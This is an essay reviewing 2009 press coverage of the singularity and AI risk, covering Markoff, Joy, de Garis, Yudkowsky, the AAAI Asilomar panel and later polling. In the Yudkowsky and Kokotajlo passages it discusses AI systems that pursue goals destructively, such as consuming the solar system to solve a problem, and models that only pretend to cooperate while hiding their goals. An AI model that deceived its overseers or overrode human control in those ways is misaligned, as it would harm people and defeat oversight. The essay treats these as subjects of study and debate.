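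A year before, *Spectrum*, the magazine of the engineers' professional body IEEE, had published a special report on the singularity. The contributors included Brooks, the science writer John Horgan, and the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, who study consciousness. Even Vinge had taken the possibility of failure seriously in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), a talk on long-term thinking.

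The best technical objection available in 2009 was that even a much faster computer would still need someone to write a program for general intelligence. The only known example of such intelligence was the brain, and nobody understood how it worked. A graph of hardware prices can't show when someone will discover how to write that program, so Kurzweil's date could be wrong by decades or centuries even if every point on his graph was accurate.

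Armstrong and Sotala put this as a distinction between grind and insight. Project managers can often predict how long a large amount of known work will take, but nobody can predict when a new idea will come. They pointed out that mathematicians rarely tried to guess when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. People who forecast that AI will arrive when computers match the brain's speed treat the problem as pure grind, and Armstrong and Sotala complained that these forecasters often failed to show that no insight was needed.

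Kurzweil replied that engineers could copy the brain, but this only moved the difficulty to brain scanning. A better reply is that people can produce an intelligent system without understanding intelligence. Evolution produced intelligence by trial and error. In deep learning, engineers give a network of simple units many examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the strengths of the network's connections until its answers improve. Nobody writes down the rules the network uses. The engineers still need ideas, but much of the remaining work becomes routine, because larger networks with more data and computing usually do better.

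The history of this method complicates the argument from broken promises. In his 2016 article, Markoff cited a 1958 New York Times report on the Navy's plans for a "thinking machine" based on Frank Rosenblatt's neural networks, which was expected to take about a year to build and cost about $100,000. The date and the budget were absurd, but deep learning, which succeeded more than half a century later, descends from the kind of network Rosenblatt was building.

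The objection was strong in 2009 but has since lost most of its force. In November 2026 mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI. Armstrong and Sotala had suspected that it wasn't "right on the cusp of being solved", and in 2012 the pair were right. But the proof means machines can now contribute to the kind of work that Armstrong and Sotala had used to illustrate insight.

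After reading Kurzweil's book in 2008, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *The Singularity Is Far*. He accepted that people might have superintelligent AI and uploaded minds in a century, but he thought this less likely than his fellow nerds did, and no excuse for neglecting war, poverty or climate change. In 2022 he took leave from the University of Texas to work on AI safety at OpenAI. In November 2026 he announced on his blog that AI had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing. His advice about poverty and climate change still holds, but his claim that the singularity is far now looks dated.

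### Markoff's own doubts

Markoff became more openly sceptical as AI improved. In *Our Masters, Slaves or Partners?* (2015), he wrote that there was "no evidence" that machines were close to thinking in a human sense, though he had little doubt that AI would soon imitate much of what people do. He worried more that people would stop thinking for themselves, just as drivers who rely on satellite navigation lose their sense of direction.

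In *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, published that May, Markoff (2015) contrasted warnings about AI from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates with a robot contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The robots would have an hour to complete eight tasks, such as driving a vehicle and opening a door, that a person could probably finish in under ten minutes. Human operators would guide them by radio. Gill Pratt, who ran the contest, told Markoff that machines had become much better at perception but had made little progress in "cognition", the planning and reasoning needed for real autonomy.

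The final in June went much as Markoff expected. In his Edge interview that July, he said that only three of the robots completed the course and that the winner took about 45 minutes. Most failed at the door, and Brooks joked that anyone worried about the Terminator should keep their doors closed.

Clumsy robots are poor evidence about intelligence because, as Markoff's article mentions, the tasks that people find easiest, such as fetching a coin from a pocket, are among the hardest for machines. A system that can't open a door may still be able to write software or prove theorems. Musk and Hawking hadn't said the danger depended on dexterous robots. Pratt's point about cognition was much more relevant, and it is the part of the article that later progress has most clearly overtaken.

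In the same interview, Markoff said of the idea that AI threatened human existence, "I simply don't see it." He added that machines replacing people didn't matter to him or his interviewer if it wouldn't happen in their lifetimes. Kelly had accused believers of fitting their predictions to their own lifespans, and Markoff, though a sceptic, also used his lifespan to decide what to worry about.

By April 2016 the program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. Markoff responded in the Times that, according to most researchers, his readers wouldn't be obsolete "for a long time, if ever". This time he gave technical reasons: biologists didn't fully understand intelligence, so programmers had no good model to simulate, and Moore's law seemed about to stall. Both points were reasonable, but neither showed that progress required a model of the brain, and AlphaGo had just won without one.

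Seven years later, after the release of ChatGPT, he was much less certain. He told the Emerson Collective podcast that AI was "a phase change" and that he couldn't pretend to know how it would "shake out". That February, in a small resort town in New Zealand, he had turned on the radio, heard two hosts joking about chatbots, and realised that the technology had spread around the world in three months. He still answered "I'm so skeptical" when asked how convinced he was about AI's future impact.

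Markoff gave several reasons for his doubts. A chatbot had written a short biography of a former colleague that contained four facts, all wrong. The first AI agents made "great demos" but didn't work yet. Driverless cars had taken far longer than their makers promised, and Markoff had said for years that he would pay if one ever drove him from San Francisco to Palo Alto for dinner. In November 2025 Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened freeway rides on that route to the public, so he can now make that trip. In an undated interview, Fortin's *Perspectives of an AI Legend*, he said he worried most about whether people would use these tools to make humanity more intelligent or to "dumb down" the species.

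The doubt that has held up best is one Markoff raised in his 2015 interview but not in the 2009 essay. He said that new technology takes longer to deploy than people think. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a fuller version of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

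This kind of scepticism can hold up despite a great deal of technical progress, because an advance such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't change how a hospital is organised. It is less reassuring about AI research, where the companies that build the models can use them to develop the next generation without waiting for anyone else to change.

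## How the dangers of AI were reported in May and July 2009

The sceptics in Markoff's May essay mostly doubted the predicted dates. Those who were worried disagreed about what would go wrong. Joy feared what people would do with new technology, de Garis feared a war over whether to build superior machines, and Yudkowsky feared the machines themselves.

Markoff conflated two of these worries. He wrote that Yudkowsky was "concerned about the same potential outcome" as de Garis, which in context means a global war between people, but Yudkowsky's proposal was unrelated to such a war.

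### Joy's catastrophe and de Garis's war

Joy traced his unease to a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, where Kurzweil told the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or fuse with them. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) were more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and closely guarded information, but a small group could misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone. Their products might also copy themselves, so an engineered plague or a self-replicating machine could keep spreading after its release, unlike a bomb, which explodes once.

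In 2009 Joy told Markoff, "I wasn't saying we would be supplanted by something," but he had come very close to saying it in his essay. There he expected the first intelligent robots around 2030 and was uncomfortable that he might be making tools for a technology that "may replace our species". Markoff could have challenged him, because Markoff (2000) had covered the essay for the Times and described its superintelligent machines competing with people for resources. Markoff (2000) also explained Joy's remedy, "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and some of the research behind them. The May 2009 article included the catastrophe but left out this remedy.

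Joy's point about small groups fits biology better than AI. Training a leading AI model takes enormous data centres, which a lone fanatic would not have. But anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it as easily as any other file.

De Garis had been making his forecast for twenty years. *What If AI Succeeds* (de Garis, 1989) suggested that the politics of the next century would center on which species should be dominant, and called for a world conference on the matter. His 2008 conference paper, *The Artilect War*, predicted "artilects", or artificial intellects, with a trillion trillion times the capacity of a human brain. "Cosmists" would want to build them, "Terrans" would want to stop this, and "Cyborgs" would want to become artilects themselves. Fearing extermination, the Terrans would strike first, before the machines grew too strong. The Cosmists would anticipate this and arm themselves.

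He expected billions of deaths, a figure he reached by extrapolating from the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars, the First World War and the Second. Three wars are weak evidence of a trend, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. His reasoning about the first strike is better, since a side that expects to get weaker has a motive to attack early. But his scenario requires decades in which everyone can watch the machines improve while parties form and armies prepare, and a fast intelligence explosion would not leave time for that.

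His evidence that humanity would divide evenly was a show of hands at his own talks, which usually split between 50/50 and 60/40. He was also involved in the quarrel he predicted, since he was directing a four-year project in China to build an artificial brain from 15,000 neural network modules. He described himself as "highly ambivalent" about building artilects. Markoff mentioned neither the project nor this ambivalence.

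### What Yudkowsky meant by "friendly"

Markoff wrote that friendly AI would keep machines "our servants or equals rather than our masters", which describes who gives orders to whom. Yudkowsky (2001) was writing about the AI's goals. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he defined the problem as getting AI systems that can make real-world plans to act in ways that benefit people and don't harm them. He ruled out any solution that relied on keeping the AI stupid or deceived, and assumed that nobody could restrain it by force.

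By this definition, a perfectly obedient servant can be a disaster. Yudkowsky mentioned the golem of folklore, which follows orders so literally that it polishes the dishes until they are as thin as paper. He also described a standard worry that an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis would turn the whole solar system into a computer to do it, killing everyone. The AI in this example does not rebel. A friendly AI, on the other hand, might be far more powerful than any government. Yudkowsky expected "Guardians" to come first and companions later, and most of Markoff's readers would have classed a guardian as one of the "masters".

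He thought the talk of slaves and rebels came from human instincts. People resent low status because their ancestors competed for rank in small tribes, and a machine with a different origin would have no reason to share that resentment. He therefore thought safeguards against an uprising would come too late: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

Yudkowsky (2006) developed the argument in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book published in 2008. He cited an experiment in which people heard stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth. When they retold the stories, they still tended to give it human limitations. He compared making AI safe to building a bridge. Engineers can design a structure that will hold thirty tons, even though they can't say whether an arbitrary one will. He described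 a path to catastrophe in which researchers build a working system without understanding why it works, and wrongly believe that it will be friendly.

He dismissed rebellion on the grounds that complicated human instincts don't appear in source code by accident. That argument has a weakness that was harder to see at the time. Companies now train language models on vast amounts of human writing, which is full of resentment and revolt, so a model could pick up human patterns of behaviour that nobody deliberately put there.

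Markoff covered all this in one sentence, so some loss was unavoidable, but his wording made the problem sound like one of discipline. The same idea returned in July in a caption under a photograph of a robot, "Servant now, master later?" Yudkowsky has since stopped believing that an engineering solution will arrive in time. In 2001 he put a minus sign beside relinquishment in his list of policies, but in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) he and Nate Soares called for a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence.

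### The panel

When Markoff wrote about Silicon Valley's enthusiasts, a group of established researchers had already met to discuss the same ideas. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The 25 members listed by AAAI include Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell, but nobody Markoff had quoted in May.

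Horvitz wanted his profession to respond to the singularity's promoters. "Technologists are replacing religion," he told Markoff, adding that their ideas resonated with the Rapture. Horvitz was seriously making a comparison that MacLeod had made as a joke, though he also set up a panel to examine the ideas.

The panel worked in three subgroups. David McAllester led the one on the pace of progress and the control of AI, and David Waltz led the one on ethics and law. Milind Tambe's subgroup was to study disruptive advances, though the chairs later described its subject as shorter-term challenges. After several months of emails and telephone calls, members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

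### Three accounts of one meeting

In July, after some attendees of the private meeting had begun to talk about it, Markoff reported on it in the New York Times article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). His second paragraph described scientists who were "impressed and alarmed" by progress in AI and were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control.

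A month later the chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), published their own account, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. It recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on control had suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

The body of the New York Times article is much closer to the chairs' version than its headline, which alone would have given readers nearly the opposite idea. Markoff wrote that the researchers "generally discounted" highly centralised superintelligences and the idea his May essay had opened with, that intelligence might spring up by itself from the Internet. They worried more about lost jobs, robots that could kill on their own, and criminals who might use synthetic speech to impersonate people. Newspaper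 editors usually write the headlines, so Markoff may not have been responsible for the mismatch.

The debate about limiting research is harder to find in the chairs' account, which proposes no limits. Markoff had some basis for reporting one, since AAAI had asked the panel to consider guidelines for research and Horvitz told him that some work might belong in a high-security laboratory.

They also differed over why the venue was chosen. In 1975 molecular biologists had met at Asilomar to discuss the new technique of moving genes between organisms, after halting some of their own experiments. Markoff wrote that the AI researchers "purposefully evoked" that meeting. Horvitz and Selman agreed that they had the symbolism in mind, but said they chose Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They insisted that the only parallel was that scientists were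 taking responsibility for their work. The biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI researchers often found their field's progress disappointing. This account came a month after a front-page story and reads rather like a correction.

Markoff's date for the meeting, 25 February, is probably wrong. AAAI gives 21–22 February, which was a weekend.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who knew several of the panellists, thought Markoff's article read "a bit like a bad science fiction story". But McAllester told him he thought the singularity could come within the next couple of decades and would definitely come eventually, Fortnow wrote in *The Singularity* (2009), a post on his blog, Computational Complexity. Neither Markoff nor the chairs had reported this. McAllester expected two milestones. First, people would be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when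 automated help lines became useful. An "AI chain reaction", much like Good's intelligence explosion, would follow.

So the man in charge of the subgroup on control took seriously what the panel doubted "overall". The chairs' wording allows for his view, but they gave no count of opinions and mentioned no dissent. Fortnow's post doesn't justify the headline either, since it records a forecast by McAllester but no alarm. Fortnow believed that people think in ways no machine can, and that there would never be a singularity. McAllester's first milestone has since been reached, and forecasters now disagree about his second.

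The larger problem with the chairs' advice to reassure the public was that they recommended sharing the reasons for scientists' comfort without giving those reasons. The closest they came was to mention the field's slow progress, which Markoff had also used to comfort his readers in May. A book on the singularity later reprinted the document as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), with replies from the AI researcher Itamar Arel and from Vinge. Arel thought a breakthrough might well come in the near future, and that simply dismissing such scenarios could prove a historic mistake. Vinge was friendlier. He welcomed the panel's interest in collaboration between people and machines, and said nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, because more and more people would work on it anyway.

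### What came of the panel

Some of the panel's proposals have held up better than its reassurance. Despite their doubts, members agreed that researchers should look for ways to understand and verify the range of behaviour of complex systems, to reduce surprises. Some wanted a clearer definition of "intelligence explosion" and an analysis of the forms it might take, so that researchers could judge how likely each was. This was sensible, because much depends on whether each improvement leads to more than one further improvement. The panel also asked for machines that could explain their reasoning, and for work on malicious software that learns, before any criminal had built it.

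Markoff had told readers to expect a report later in 2009, but it seems never to have appeared. The 2012 reprint still described the final version as not yet issued, and AAAI's page for the panel has only the chairs' interim report and some slides.

The panel led to a longer project. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) explained that many of the panel's questions were too large for a single study, so he had proposed a permanent one to Stanford University. A new group of experts would assess the field every five years for at least a century. Horvitz included loss of control in his list of topics, and asked whether it was possible and how it might happen. He wanted studies that would either show the fears to be unfounded or suggest ways to reduce the danger. His position was more open than the panel's, though he still thought delays in putting useful AI to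 work would probably do more harm.

The first Stanford study, published in 2016, focused on everyday life in North American cities in 2030. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz and Stone (2018), who had both served on the 2009 panel, defended the study's focus on specialised systems, arguing that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". The organisers had expected to spend several years preparing the study, but had to hurry because AI was entering daily life so quickly.

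### How typical the coverage was

Horvitz later helped measure how the Times had covered his field. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) collected more than three million articles the newspaper had published since January 1986. They picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned artificial intelligence or robots, and paid three online workers to rate each one for relevance and optimism and to mark which hopes and concerns from a list appeared in it.

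Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. Loss of control came up only 231 times, or fewer than eight times a year, but as a share of articles about AI it had more than tripled since the 1980s. Markoff's two articles were therefore unusual in giving the danger so much space, and were early examples of a growing trend. Overall coverage of AI rose steeply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz noted that this followed both the revival of neural networks and the front-page story about Asilomar, but didn't claim to know the cause.

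These figures are rough, partly because a single worker's tick was enough to label a paragraph. When the researchers checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong, though requiring two ticks would have missed about 40 percent of the real cases. The method also loses context. Fast and Horvitz illustrated the fear of losing control with Markoff's "impressed and alarmed" paragraph from July 2009. One such paragraph is enough to count the whole article as expressing the concern, even though the same article reports that the experts discounted superintelligence. The trend shows how often articles raised the fear, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the people in them shared it.

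John Horgan's essay on the singularity, "Science Cult", was harsher. It appeared on Newsweek's website in the same month as Markoff's article, and Zimmer recalled it as "devastating". The Times soon returned to the subject with a two-page feature in its business section. Reason's *The Singularity Goes Mainstream* called the feature "fairly respectful".

From 2023 the Times treated the danger of AI as news in its own right. That May, Cade Metz reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. Two years later the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo at length. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) still opened by asking when Skynet would be operational, but he also asked where an AI gets the goals it actually pursues. Kokotajlo answered that they grow out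 of training, that nobody can look inside a model to check them, and that a model may only be pretending to cooperate. Yudkowsky had feared something similar in 2006, and Times readers could now follow the reasoning. Journalists also still compared AI to people. In October 2026 CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* (2026) covered the Times journalist's new book on the race to superintelligence, and its headline quoted him calling the machines "very intelligent, charming sociopaths".

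### The "dominant political question"

De Garis's political forecast looks less eccentric now than in 2009. In October 2026, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reported that 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, held that view, while 8 percent thought development was too slow. A September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, found that 73 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

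But an issue can worry people in polls without being dominant. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, described candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The public also hadn't split evenly, as de Garis's audiences did, though the pollsters asked about the speed of development and he had asked whether to build artilects at all. The war he predicted isn't due until late in the century. So far there is no Terran party, and politicians of both parties are courting the same worried voters.
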